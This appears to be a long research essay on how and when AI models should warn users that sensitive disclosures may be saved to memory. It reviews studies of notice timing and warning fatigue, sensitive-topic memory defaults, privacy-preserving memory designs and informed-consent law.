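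In 2013, Wang and colleagues tried three kinds of privacy nudge on Facebook, one of which delayed each post so that the writer could reconsider it. Users liked having time to correct typos, improve a post or cancel it. This is better evidence of what they thought of the delay than of how much private information it kept off Facebook. The 20-second wait in the chatbot experiment achieved much less, perhaps because participants were reconsidering only a yes-or-no answer rather than something they had written.

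A notice can become useless if there is a delay between it and the decision it is meant to inform. In *Sleights of Privacy* (2013), Adjerid, Acquisti and colleagues told students who would see their answers, then asked them personal questions. Students disclosed less when the audience included teaching staff as well as other students, but a 15-second delay between the notice and the questions eliminated this effect. Unlike the Facebook delay, which came after people had written something and before anyone else could see it, this one came before the decision, when people needed to have the notice in mind.

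If a notice can lose its effect within 15 seconds, one shown at the start of a chat is unlikely to influence what someone types ten minutes later. Even a notice in the reply may not affect the next disclosure if the user first spends a few minutes reading the draft. The assistant might have to repeat the warning when the user mentions something new, but frequent warnings would cause other problems.

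### When control makes people share more

A notice that offers control can increase disclosure. In *Misplaced Confidences* (2013), Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein found that people were more willing to reveal private information when they felt in control of its publication, even if strangers were more likely to see it. They called this the control paradox.

In one experiment, students filled in profiles for a campus website. One group expected the site to publish every profile, and the other expected it to publish a random half. The second group revealed less, although their answers were less likely to appear. They seem to have responded to the control they lost through random selection rather than to the lower risk.

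One of the ten students in the panel study behaved similarly. After opting out of model training and turning off memory, he trusted the company's promise not to train on his chats and stopped using the panel to hide personal details. One student is weak evidence, but someone who reads "You can delete this at any time" might also decide that it is safe to mention the hospital stay.

Sharing more may get users better help at little extra risk if the controls work and users understand them. Problems arise when people feel more in control than they are, so the warning should mention the main thing a control doesn't do. For example, the assistant could say, "A temporary chat won't add to memory, but the company may keep a copy for up to 30 days."

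### What carries over to a conversation

The advice to put a notice close to the decision probably applies to assistants as well as to apps. It fits the results on recall and on the 15-second delay, and people in a conversation have at least as many distractions as people using an app. The effect of wording should carry over too, because Leschanowsky and colleagues found it in a chatbot. The assistant should avoid questions that assume the user wants to save or to delete.

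The size of the effect on location sharing is less likely to carry over to memory warnings. Many apps work well without a person's location, so people can turn off access and lose almost nothing. But the user with the email mentioned the diagnosis for a reason, and may want the assistant to remember it when they next need help with their schedule. If few people delete memories after a warning, they may have ignored it, or they may have read it and been happy for the assistant to remember.

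If the app can check messages on the user's device, a notice before sending gives the most protection. Otherwise, the model's earliest chance to give a specific warning is its first reply after a sensitive disclosure. Checking with the user when the system recalls the information also helps, because it covers disclosures the detector missed at first. It can't replace an earlier warning, because by then the system has kept the information for weeks.

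The evidence above leaves open the main question of whether a memory warning changes what people tell an assistant about their own lives. To find out, researchers would need to randomly assign willing users to receive no warning, a warning in the assistant's words or the same warning as an interface element. Some groups would see the warning before sending a message, and others would see it in the reply. The app would have to display the assistant's words when that version appeared before sending. The researchers would then compare what people went on to disclose, which controls they used and what remained in memory a month later. They would also need to ask whether people were satisfied with the result, since fewer disclosures could simply mean worse help.

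Such an experiment would need many participants or a long time, because sensitive disclosures are rare. It would also need software that counts these disclosures without showing them to the researchers, so that the study doesn't expose details such as a participant's diagnosis to more people.

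## Warning fatigue

Warning fatigue is the decline in people's attention as they see more warnings, especially needless ones. Most experiments on privacy notices show people a notice once or a few times, but someone might use an assistant every day for years. A memory warning that works well the first time may hardly work the fiftieth time. If the user with the email has skipped 49 warnings about things that didn't matter, they will probably skip the one about their diagnosis too.

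### Why people stop responding

One reason for warning fatigue is habituation, a weaker response to something a person sees repeatedly. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) explains that people form a mental model of a warning when they first see it, then unconsciously compare later warnings with it and pay less attention to the ones that match. This can happen even if every warning is correct.

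People also learn to distrust warnings that turn out to be wrong. If an assistant gives a user needless warnings about a character in their novel, a chemistry question and a friend's recipe, the user has good reason to expect the next warning to be needless too. Making that warning look different wouldn't help, because the user is judging it by the earlier ones.

A warning can also get in the way of what someone is trying to do. A user with a meeting in five minutes may press "Send anyway" on the first memory warning they see, before they have grown used to warnings or begun to distrust them.

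Researchers usually see only that someone dismissed a warning, not why. Akhawe and Felt (2013) point out in *Alice in Warningland* that people who continue past a browser warning may have ignored it or may have correctly judged that they were safe.

### Browser warnings that people heeded

Akhawe and Felt studied 25.4 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox showed in May and June 2013 to people who had agreed to share usage data. The warnings filled the page and discouraged people from continuing. Some were about malware or phishing (using sites to trick people into giving away information). Others were certificate warnings, which appear when a browser can't confirm a website's identity. The table shows the share of warnings that people clicked through to reach the site.

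| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Earlier laboratory studies had suggested that most people don't heed such warnings, but people in this study usually heeded every kind except Chrome's certificate warnings. The malware and phishing warnings were nearly always correct, but certificate warnings often appear because a server is badly set up. An earlier study found that a fifth of the thousand most popular secure sites triggered a false one. The low rates at which people ignored malware and phishing warnings therefore fit the idea that people respond to warnings they have reason to trust.

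People clicked through Chrome's certificate warnings twice as often as Firefox's, and accuracy doesn't explain the difference. On some important sites, such as PayPal, Chrome gave people no way past the warning. People would probably have heeded many of these warnings, so leaving them out of the results may have raised Chrome's click-through rate. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could account for up to 15 points of the 37-point gap.

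Firefox also remembered when someone had chosen to trust a site, while Chrome warned them on every visit. Suppose someone leaves one site after a warning but trusts another and visits it nine times. Firefox would record one click-through in two warnings and Chrome nine in ten, although the person behaved the same way. The extra warnings may also have fatigued Chrome users, but the study couldn't separate the two effects.

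Comparing errors within Chrome gives better evidence of fatigue. The most common certificate error accounted for 56% of Chrome's certificate warnings, and people clicked through it 82% of the time, about half the time within 1.7 seconds. An expired certificate accounted for 18%, and people clicked through it 57% of the time and more slowly. Habituation would produce this pattern, but the errors also differ in other ways. For example, an expired certificate often affects a site that used to work, so the warning may surprise people more.

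Making a warning harder to dismiss didn't seem to help much. People bypassed Chrome's malware warning more often than Firefox's, even though Chrome's took two clicks to bypass and Firefox's took one. Few people looked for an explanation either. They clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of Chrome's certificate warnings, so a memory warning shouldn't put its main point behind a link.

The laboratory studies may have exaggerated how often people ignore warnings. In one that Akhawe and Felt discuss, more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through, either because they felt safe there or because they wanted to complete the task. Outside the laboratory, people also feel pressure to finish a task, such as when they need to read an email quickly.

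### Five days in a scanner and three weeks on a phone

Vance and colleagues measured habituation more directly by scanning the brains of 15 people and tracking their eyes on five consecutive days. Each day the participants saw 40 security warnings four times each, mixed with other images. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the rest varied by gaining a symbol, turning red, jiggling or growing.

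Activity in visual areas of the brain fell as the warnings repeated. Participants also looked at fewer points on the screen, about 9 per image on the first day and 7 on the fifth. Their attention only partly recovered overnight. Attention fell more slowly for the warnings that changed, but it didn't recover more overnight.

People don't normally look at 160 warnings a day in a scanner, so the researchers also ran a three-week field experiment with 102 students. They built an app store and asked the students to install and rank three apps on their own phones each weekday. Before each download, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The students were told to reject any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as recording audio at any time, and had to pass a quiz on them. They saw an average of 4.7 warnings a day, about a third of which listed a risky permission.

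At the start, students in both groups rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, students whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55%, while those whose warnings changed rejected 76%. Habituation therefore seems to affect decisions as well as attention, even at a few warnings a day.

The paper's statistical model shows how the effect builds up. If *n* is the number of warnings a student has already seen, and the warnings always look the same, the chance of rejecting a risky app is roughly

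1 / (1 + e^−(2.082 − 0.027*n*)).

This formula leaves out the recovery after a day's break. Each warning reduces the odds of rejection by only about 2.7%, which would be hard to notice. But the average student saw about 71 warnings in three weeks, and with *n* = 71 the formula gives 54%, close to what the researchers observed. Each warning that changed reduced the odds by about 1.2%.

Habituation probably explains only part of the decline. Most of the warnings listed nothing risky, and the apps were safe, so students could also have learned that ignoring a warning did no harm. They could have learned this equally well from warnings that changed, so the 21-point difference between the groups is probably due to habituation. The 11-point fall in the group with changing warnings may partly reflect distrust or impatience.

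Users could also be tired of warnings before an assistant shows them one. Vance and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 81% of participants ignored a download warning. More than half of those who ignored it later blamed their daily exposure to warnings in general.

### Phone permissions, cookie notices and hospital alerts

People may also ignore a warning because they don't understand it. Android phones used to list an app's permissions at installation, much like the app store in the field experiment. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) found that only 17% of participants paid attention to the list. In its online survey, only 3% of people correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. Showing such a list less often would do little to help people who don't understand it.

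A phone can instead ask for permission when an app tries to use something, but this can produce far too many questions. For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues recorded what apps did on 36 people's phones for a week. Participants wanted to block more than a third of the requests the researchers asked them about, but the apps requested access so often that asking the user every time would have been impractical. An assistant that warned about every detail it might remember would have the same problem.

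A person's response to a cookie notice can reveal little about what they want. *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling et al., 2019) tested different notices on more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. Moving the notice changed how many people interacted with it, and highlighting or preselecting an option had a large effect on what they chose. Someone who wants to read an article has a reason to press whatever closes the notice fastest. Likewise, if many users press a button on a memory warning, they may just want it out of their way.

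Even experts can develop warning fatigue when the stakes are high. Hospital software alerts doctors when a prescription may be dangerous, such as when two drugs interact. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006), a review, found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts. Some overrides were surely right, since a doctor may already know about an interaction and be monitoring the patient. But if doctors dismiss this many alerts about their patients' safety, users are unlikely to be more attentive to alerts about what an assistant will remember.

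Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) found that clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received about the same patient during one visit. Visits with many reminders may differ from other visits in ways that explain some of this drop. Still, the finding suggests that an assistant shouldn't give several memory warnings in one conversation, even if each is correct.

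### Chatbots that repeat that they are not human

Twelve US states have passed laws on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. All twelve require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Some require this only at the start, while others require repeated or constant notices.

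New York requires a notice at the start of an interaction and every three hours while it continues. The requirement covers all users, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. California's first law, SB 243, also set a three-hour interval, but only for users the company knows are minors. That notice must also remind them to take a break, according to the text in ETO AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*.

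California has since moved away from a fixed interval. In September 2026, the governor signed Adam's Law, which replaces the earlier rules for minors (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). From July 2027, companies that allow children to use their companion chatbots must give those children a notice that is "reinforced periodically during extended interactions" (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). Companies can choose the timing, but they have little guidance on how often they must repeat the notice.

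UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* reports that Linnea Laestadius, who studies public health, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media, doubt that compulsory reminders will do much for people who have knowingly chosen to talk to a chatbot. They also think reminders could worsen the distress of people who are already isolated. The risk probably depends on the subject of the conversation, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*.

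The paper is an opinion piece, not an experiment, so it offers reasons to test the reminders but doesn't show that they fail. According to Michigan State University (2026), the researchers want studies of the best wording and of how reminders affect emotional dependence.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's first argument applies less strongly to memory warnings. Most people who use a companion chatbot presumably know that it isn't human, but many users of ordinary assistants don't know how memory works, so they can learn something from the first memory warning. By the tenth, they already know what the warning contains, and it has become more like the reminders that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo criticise.

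The concern about distress does apply to memory warnings. Someone who has just told an assistant about abuse could easily take an immediate notice about data storage as a rebuff. It would be kinder for the assistant to respond to the disclosure first and mention memory later, even though the person might disclose more in the meantime.

### How many warnings one user would see

Suppose someone sends an assistant 20 messages a day, and its detector wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. They will see about one needless warning a day. If about 0.6% of their messages are sensitive, as in the donated ChatGPT data, and the detector catches 90% of those, they will see a correct warning about once every nine days.

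The table compares this with other rules over 30 days, or 600 messages. The row for topics assumes that the detector's flags are spread evenly over the 15 categories in *What should AI forget?* The rows for saved memories assume that the system saves something from 9% of messages, as ChatGPT did in the donated data, and that 7% of the entries are sensitive. The 9%, like the 0.6%, may be too high for conversations in general.

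| When the assistant warns | Needless warnings | Correct warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Whenever the detector flags a message | 30 | 3 |
| The first time it flags each topic | 12 | 1 |
| The first time it flags anything in the account | Probably 1 | Probably 0 |
| Whenever the system saves a memory | 50 | 4 |
| When the detector flags a memory the system has just saved | 2 or 3 | 3 |

Warning once per topic more than halves warnings in the first month and almost eliminates them afterwards. But nine out of ten flags are wrong, so the assistant will probably have used its only health warning on something trivial before the user mentions the diagnosis. It could reduce this problem by wording the first warning broadly: "Memory is on, so health details you mention may carry over into later chats." This warning would still be useful after a false alarm if the user remembered it.

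Warning users once per account causes almost no fatigue, but a user may disclose a diagnosis six months after seeing the warning.

Checking memories as the system saves them works best in this example, but only if the system saves them during the conversation. Announcing every save would produce more notices than any other rule in the table, and most would be about things like a preference for short answers.

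The phone experiment gives a rough idea of how soon warnings at these rates might lose their effect. The average student saw 71 warnings, a total the user would reach in about nine weeks at 33 a month, or about a year at six a month. The two settings are too different to expect the same fall in response. Warnings spread over months give users more time to recover, but the students had a stronger reason to pay attention, because they could lose course credit if they reviewed too many risky apps.

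### What might reduce fatigue

**Frequency caps.** A company could limit warnings to one per conversation or one per week. The overnight recovery that Vance and colleagues found supports spacing warnings out. They also cite an online experiment in which showing a message more often reduced the share of people who immediately noticed a change in it to a third. But these studies don't show what limit would suit an assistant. Akhawe and Felt advise estimating, before a system launches, how many warnings it will produce.

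A simple cap on warnings could also block the most important one. If the assistant has already used its weekly warning on a remark about a disappointing date, it wouldn't warn the user who mentions a diagnosis later that week. Letting serious disclosures override the cap would be better, but this works only if the detector can judge severity.

A company also has to decide what counts as one conversation. Davis Polk points out that New York's law doesn't specify when one interaction ends and another begins. Some people keep a single chat open for months, while others start a new one for every question. A limit based on time would treat them more equally.

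Varying the form of warnings has the best experimental support, because the students who saw changing warnings made better decisions for three weeks. The researchers needed 16 designs and rotated them every few days, so the effect might not last for years. Red backgrounds and jiggling would also be a bad fit for a notice about a psychiatric diagnosis, especially if someone else can see the screen. And if most warnings are false alarms, making them harder to overlook would just make them more irritating.

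Warning only when the user can act is sensible and fits the browser evidence, since people who saw a malware warning could protect themselves by leaving the page. None of these studies tested this rule separately. It would also remove fewer warnings than it might seem to. When memory is on, the user can nearly always delete a chat or an entry, so the rule would mainly prevent warnings in temporary chats and in accounts with memory turned off, where an accurate assistant would give no warning anyway.

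**Learning what the user wants.** Research on phone permissions is encouraging. In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017), Wijesekera and colleagues used data from 131 people to build a system that predicted whether a user would allow a request and asked only when the prediction was uncertain. It was right 96.8% of the time and made about a quarter as many errors as existing systems.

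An assistant would have much less to learn from, because it might give only three correct warnings a month. Someone who dismisses a warning about hay fever may still want one about bipolar disorder. Users also might not intend their choice to be permanent. When Firefox users decided whether to trust a site, the option to remember their decision was ticked by default, and about a fifth of them unticked it. "Don't remind me about health this month" may therefore be a better option than "Never remind me about health."

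### A sentence or a pop-up

It is hard to predict whether a warning in the assistant's own words would tire people more or less than a pop-up. The experiments above used pages, boxes and alerts, and none compared these with a sentence in a chatbot's reply.

A warning given as a sentence doesn't block the user's task, so the user has no button to press in a hurry. The model can also vary the wording and refer to what the user has just said, which might slow habituation. But Vance and colleagues changed colours, symbols and movement, which people can notice before they read anything. A reworded sentence in the same place may look just like the last one, and models tend to repeat stock phrases.

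When the warning is a sentence in the assistant's answer, users can't close it and may learn to skip the paragraph where it usually appears. From the evidence on other warnings, my best guess is that a sentence irritates users less each time than those warnings do but loses their attention about as quickly.

False alarms could do more damage when they come from the assistant than from a banner. People can learn to ignore a banner that is often wrong and still trust the assistant, but if the assistant keeps giving needless warnings, they may start to skip its other cautions too. The user with the email might then miss its warning that ibuprofen can raise lithium to a dangerous level.

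## Protecting sensitive information by default instead

A company could avoid many memory warnings by not keeping sensitive information. If the system never adds the diagnosis to memory, the user with the email doesn't need a warning that it may carry over. But the assistant also forgets things the user would have liked it to remember.

The broadest protection is to leave memory off until the user turns it on. This protects people who have never heard of memory, but they may never learn that it could save them from repeating themselves. Excluding only sensitive topics gives up much less. In the ChatGPT data that users donated, about 7% of saved memories contained special-category data such as health or religion, so a perfect filter would keep the other 93%.

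### Claude's sensitive-topics setting

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, adopted this approach on August 25, 2026. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* announced that memory would be on by default for consumer accounts but would leave out topics such as health, ethnicity, religion, politics and gender identity. The detailed rules are in Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, a help page:

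- The first time Claude declines to save something because it is sensitive, it shows a notice in the chat. The user can turn on "Include sensitive topics in memory" from there.
- With the setting on, Claude saves sensitive topics from then on and shows a notice each time. It doesn't go back and save earlier ones.
- If the user declines the notice or later turns the setting off, Claude removes the sensitive items it has saved.
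- Claude never saves government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history or immigration status, even if the user asks. It tells the user when it can't save something for this reason.

Claude now saves memories during the chat instead of summarising conversations afterwards, so these notices can report what it has saved rather than predict what it will save. Older versions of the mobile app can't display the notice, and on those versions Claude doesn't save the sensitive topic at all. This is a good rule for any assistant, because a technical failure then causes the assistant to remember too little about the user rather than save their diagnosis without telling them.

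*What should AI forget?* points out, though, that the list of topics doesn't mention emotional vulnerability, conflicts with other people or career-sensitive information such as a secret job search. The list also rules out account numbers but doesn't mention debt or bankruptcy. Claude kept every financial attribute in the test by Jarin and colleagues, but they ran that test before the new setting existed, so it doesn't show how well the setting works.

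Keeping the diagnosis out of memory also doesn't keep it out of later conversations. Claude can search a paid user's old chats when asked, and this feature has a separate setting that is on by default. If the user asks, "What did we say about my mornings?", the search could bring up the diagnosis. Claude also offers a monthly recap of the user's chats. Anthropic says sensitive topics never lead the recap, which doesn't rule out mentioning them further down.

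ChatGPT users have to do more to protect sensitive information. ChatGPT's memory can include such information, so OpenAI advises users to review their settings and use an unpersonalised temporary chat when they don't want this. But in September 2026, OpenAI's help page for its year-end recap still included the older assurance that ChatGPT was "trained not to proactively remember sensitive information" unless asked.

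### What people lose

Excluding health information can make an assistant's advice worse. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) describes a woman who asked ChatGPT which vaccinations she needed for a trip. A nurse had suggested four. ChatGPT suggested a fifth because of lab results the woman had uploaded earlier, and the nurse agreed with the suggestion. In Anthropic's example, Claude can remember a gluten allergy when it suggests recipes if sensitive topics are turned on.

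Disabled people may lose the most under Claude's default. Seven of the twelve people Taheri and colleagues interviewed were glad that their assistant remembered their disability. With this default, they would have to keep explaining it until they found the setting. The one-time notice makes the setting easier to find, but someone could dismiss it without realising what they were giving up.

Claude's setting is also a single switch. Someone who wants Claude to remember a gluten allergy has to allow it to save their religion and politics too, then delete any entries they don't want.

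For some disclosures, the assistant could save what the user needs and leave out the reason. The note "Prefers meetings after ten" would help with scheduling without mentioning the user's bipolar disorder. But if the same user takes lithium and asks about a new drug, the assistant needs to know about the lithium, which that note leaves out.

### FENCE and standing rules

FENCE, the memory gate in *What should AI forget?*, lets users choose what to keep out of memory. During setup, it shows the paper's 15 categories, all protected unless the user deselects them. A small model running on the user's computer then checks each message. If a message matches a protected category, FENCE keeps the whole conversation out of memory and shows a banner naming the category. The assistant can still use the information to finish the task.

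By default, FENCE also deletes the conversation after 24 hours. The user can extend that period to three days or a week, keep the conversation in the history but out of memory, or return it to normal.

Fifteen people compared FENCE with deleting memories afterwards. They did the same task with both systems, in varying order, using a fictional scenario based on something they had once wanted an AI to forget. After sending a prepared message, they had to imagine not wanting the system to keep the information.

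With the ordinary controls, only three of the fifteen found the memory page without help. Seven asked the AI to forget, and two deleted the conversation. One of the seven asked it to forget a phone number and received a confirmation, but saw that the number was still in the chat and said, "I don't believe it."

The table shows participants' median ratings and how many people gave each system the better rating. The rest rated them equally.

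| Measure | Deleting afterwards | FENCE | FENCE better | Deleting better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usability | 5.75 | 6.25 | 10 | 3 |
| Trust | 3 | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| Understanding what memory does | 3.5 | 4.5 | 12 | 1 |
| Mental effort (lower is better) | 4 | 3 | 7 | 2 |

The difference in mental effort was not statistically significant. The interviews help explain why: participants had less to monitor but more to configure.

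Participants liked being protected before the system saved anything, partly because they didn't trust that deleting something later would undo the save. One recalled rambling to an AI late at night while "half awake", when they were unlikely to think about settings. The main complaint was that FENCE excluded whole conversations. One participant pointed out that a long-running chat could contain months or years of unrelated material, and another wanted to remove only the identifying details.

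The paper argues that this protection didn't make the assistant less useful, but the study could hardly have detected such a loss. Sessions lasted about an hour, too short for participants to discover later that the assistant had forgotten something they needed. Everyone in the study had previously wanted an AI to forget something, which probably made them more favourable to FENCE than most users would be. The setup screens also explained how memory worked, and some of the improvement in understanding may have come from the explanation rather than the gate.

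False alarms could be a serious problem in everyday use. If the detector wrongly flagged 5% of harmless messages, FENCE would keep about two-thirds of 22-turn conversations out of memory and delete them the next day unless the user intervened. False alarms would do much less damage if the gate applied to individual memories rather than whole conversations.

### Keeping a vaguer version

SP-Mem, the memory system by Wang and colleagues, stores private details in two places. The memory the assistant normally searches holds an altered version, such as an alias, a partly masked number, a range or a more general description. A protected store holds the exact detail, and a key lets the system retrieve it with the user's permission.

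For the email, the searchable memory might record that the user has "a health condition that affects mornings". The assistant could use this to plan a week and ask for the diagnosis only if the user had a question about medication.

In tasks that required only the user's preferences, 16% of answers contained exact private details when the assistant used the user's full history, compared with 0.33% when it used SP-Mem. When a task called for private information but the user refused permission, the rate with SP-Mem was just over 1%.

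SP-Mem's effect on usefulness depended on the model. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 compare answers written with SP-Mem and with the full history, on tasks where the user allowed any private information the task needed. With three of the four models, SP-Mem's answers completed the task at least as well 65% to 71% of the time. With Qwen3-14B, this fell to 45%, so the full history's answer was better more than half the time. SP-Mem did better at using people's preferences, where its answers were at least as good 72% to 86% of the time, perhaps because a long history makes the relevant preferences harder to pick out.

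SP-Mem also used 26% to 31% as much text as supplying the full history. Three other memory systems used slightly less, at 21% to 27%, but their answers were usually no better than SP-Mem's and often worse.

This benchmark used synthetic users, and its privacy measure counted only exact details. An answer that mentioned "your mood disorder" might therefore count as private, although the user's manager would learn almost as much from it as from the diagnosis.

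### Separate memories, expiry and temporary chat

A system can also keep sensitive information but restrict where the assistant uses it. *We Are Not Talking About AI Memory Enough* (Joshi, 2025) argues that users should be able to limit health memories to requests for health advice and bar them from work tasks. This rule would stop an assistant from mentioning bipolar disorder in a project plan. But the user with the email disclosed the diagnosis while asking for help with work, so a system that separated memories by conversation would file it under work. A system that separated them by subject would again have to detect what is sensitive. Either way, separation can block useful connections, such as the one between old lab results and a travel plan.

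Projects already separate memories to some extent. When Anthropic introduced project memories in 2025, it called the boundaries a "safety guardrail" for sensitive conversations. At the end of August 2026, Anthropic's help page still said that each project had its own separate memory. By late November, Claude could also use a project's memories in chats outside it, unless the user turned off "Use account memory" for that project. Someone who had relied on a project to keep a diagnosis out of other chats would have needed to notice the change. ChatGPT's project-only memory still blocks references between a project and outside chats in both directions.

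TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork* reports that users also can't keep Claude's memory on in chat without letting Cowork, Anthropic's agent for longer tasks, use it.

Expiry limits how long a memory can cause trouble. If an organisation sets its own retention period for chats and uses the newer version of Claude, Claude deletes any memory entries not updated within that period, except project memories. A diagnosis that the user mentions regularly could therefore last indefinitely, while an allergy they mention once could disappear. The system would need different limits for different facts, because two months would suit the request for later starts but not the allergy. Expiry also wouldn't stop the assistant from mentioning the diagnosis next week.

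Users can't reopen the draft from a temporary chat later unless they save the chat. Since August, Claude has added an option to turn memory off for one chat while keeping that chat in the user's history, although Claude can still find it when searching from another conversation.

### What filters miss and what remains elsewhere

Any system that excludes sensitive topics needs a detector, and the detector will make mistakes. Of the 2,050 donated memories, 144 contained special-category data. A filter with the error rates that Gemini 3.8 Flash had in the tests by Xu and colleagues would block about 136 of those 144 and miss about 8. It would also block about 107 of the other 1,906. These numbers are rough because the tests measured errors per category on messages rather than on saved memories.

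The loss of 107 memories, fewer than two for each person who had any, is modest. The 8 entries the filter missed are more worrying, because users who trusted it would have little reason to look for them.

Real systems have missed such details before. According to earlier public descriptions, ChatGPT was not supposed to intentionally keep information like the password Garimella found among the donated entries.

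Even a perfect memory filter would leave the chat itself on the company's servers. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* says the company deletes a conversation from its storage systems within 30 days after the user deletes it. FENCE doesn't solve this either, because it checks messages on the user's computer but sends them to Google's Gemini for a reply. Its designers explicitly left the provider's storage out of scope.

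### Which warnings are still necessary

With good defaults, the assistant doesn't need to warn users about each sensitive disclosure. At the rate ChatGPT saved memories in the donated data, someone who sends 600 messages a month would generate about four sensitive memories a month. A filter that blocked 94% of them would let one through about every five months. The assistant would need to explain the default only once, as Claude does when it first declines to save something. If a user saw that explanation after mentioning hay fever and then forgot it, the default would still protect a diagnosis they mentioned later.

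That explanation should cover past chats as well as memory. For the user with the email, Claude could say, "I don't save health details to memory unless you turn that on. This chat stays in your history, and I may find it if you ask me to search past chats." Without the second sentence, the user might expect more privacy than the setting provides.

People who choose to save sensitive topics still need to know what the system has saved, since they may want it to remember an allergy but not an assault. But a notice at every save could be unwelcome. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* reports an objection from David Gewirtz of ZDNET that someone who is struggling may not be reassured by a warning whenever they discuss the problem. A company could let these users choose a weekly list instead, although they would have less chance to delete an entry before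 the assistant used it.

The assistant should also say when it can't save something the user has asked it to remember. Otherwise, a person seeking help with a visa might assume it knows their immigration status and follow advice that doesn't apply to them. Companies should notify users when the rules for memory change, particularly if information from a separate project can now reach other chats.

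If the same detector controls both the filter and the warning, the user will get neither protection nor a warning when it misses a sensitive disclosure. The system would have another chance to catch the mistake if it checked saved entries again, or asked the user before using something sensitive.

The assistant still needs to warn users about sensitive information that the default doesn't cover, such as a secret job search. If the system may keep health information, as ChatGPT does, the user with the email still needs a warning about the diagnosis.

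## Informed consent and paternalism

One argument for warning the user that the assistant will remember the diagnosis is that a warning may prevent harm, such as the manager finding out about the bipolar disorder. The other, which rests on informed consent, is that people are entitled to know what a company keeps about them, even if no harm results. The main objection to both is that a warning can be paternalistic, because it treats an adult as someone who needs looking after.

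### Do people consent to memory that is on by default?

The Belmont Report, the 1979 statement of principles behind American rules on research with human subjects, divides informed consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. A patient hasn't really consented to an operation if the surgeon hid the main risk, explained it in words the patient couldn't follow, or threatened to stop treating them if they refused. A real alternative is a useful fourth condition, because a free choice means little when the only other option is to go without.

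Memory that is on by default partly meets the first condition. OpenAI describes memory at length on its help pages, but it can't disclose what background synthesis will write about the diagnosis, because nobody knows that in advance. The user can therefore consent to memory in general but not to a particular entry.

Understanding is the requirement of informed consent that is least well met. Many users don't know how memory works, and a help page can't inform the decisions of people who have never opened it. Most of the people who tried FENCE couldn't find the ordinary memory page without help.

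Voluntariness is harder to judge, because nobody forces people to use memory but most never chose it. EU law doesn't treat inaction as consent, and in the Planet49 case (2019) the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a pre-ticked box doesn't count. Asking people directly doesn't fully solve the problem, since people's choices in the experiment by Leschanowsky and colleagues depended heavily on how the chatbot asked.

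Of the conditions for informed consent, default-on memory best meets the requirement that people have alternatives. They can turn memory off or open a temporary chat and still use the assistant. But these controls are crude. The user with the email might want the assistant to remember their schedule and forget their illness, and a single switch doesn't allow that.

A memory warning mainly helps users understand what the assistant will remember. It doesn't make the default any more voluntary, and a user who reads the warning and ignores it hasn't agreed to that default. If a company wants consent, the assistant has to ask users whether they agree, and the system has to act on their answer.

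People don't normally need permission to remember what they hear. If the user told a colleague about the diagnosis, nobody would call it a failure of consent when the colleague remembered it, because the user knows that colleagues remember things and chooses whom to tell. But many people learned to use chatbots when each conversation started from scratch, and some still expect that, which is a reason to warn them about each disclosure. This reason will weaken as more people come to expect assistants to remember, but it will still apply to less obvious parts of memory, such as inferences drawn from several chats.

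### What the law requires companies to disclose

Article 13 of the GDPR requires a company that collects personal data from someone to tell them certain things at the time, including the purposes and legal basis of the processing, who will receive the data, how long the company will keep it (or how it will decide), and their rights to see, correct and erase it. Article 12 requires this information to be easily accessible and in clear and plain language.

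A good policy page that covers memory can probably meet these duties if the company links to it when people sign up. European data protection regulators, in their *Guidelines on Transparency* (2018), recommend layered notices, which put the main points first and the details behind links. They also discuss just-in-time notices as an option but don't require a new notice for every sensitive remark.

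Under the same guidelines, companies should avoid vague words such as "may" and "might" unless they can show why they need them. This is hard to follow in a memory warning, because the assistant often can't truthfully say more than "your diagnosis may carry over". A company can reasonably justify that "may" if it uses background synthesis, but not if its memory writer saves nearly every health detail.

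Article 9 is stricter, prohibiting companies from processing special-category data, such as health information, unless one of ten exceptions applies. Explicit consent for a specified purpose is the exception that best fits a consumer assistant's memory. Neither accepting general terms of service nor typing a diagnosis to get help with an email is explicit consent to a health profile. In the Lindenapotheke case (2024), the Court of Justice held that orders for medicines from an online pharmacy can be health data even when the medicines don't need a prescription. By that reasoning, a user's mention of "my lithium" would also be health data, even though it doesn't name a condition.

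If a company relies on consent for health information in Europe, a policy page is therefore unlikely to be enough. A memory warning wouldn't be enough either, because it doesn't ask the user for an answer. A question such as "Should I remember this for later chats, or leave it out?" comes much closer to being enough.

California's consumer privacy law requires less: a notice at or before the point of collection. The notice must state which categories of personal information the business collects, including sensitive ones, the purposes, whether it sells or shares the information, and how long it keeps each category or how it decides that. A business that collects information online can do this by linking to the relevant section of its privacy policy. People can tell the business to limit some uses of sensitive information, but the business generally doesn't have to ask adults first.

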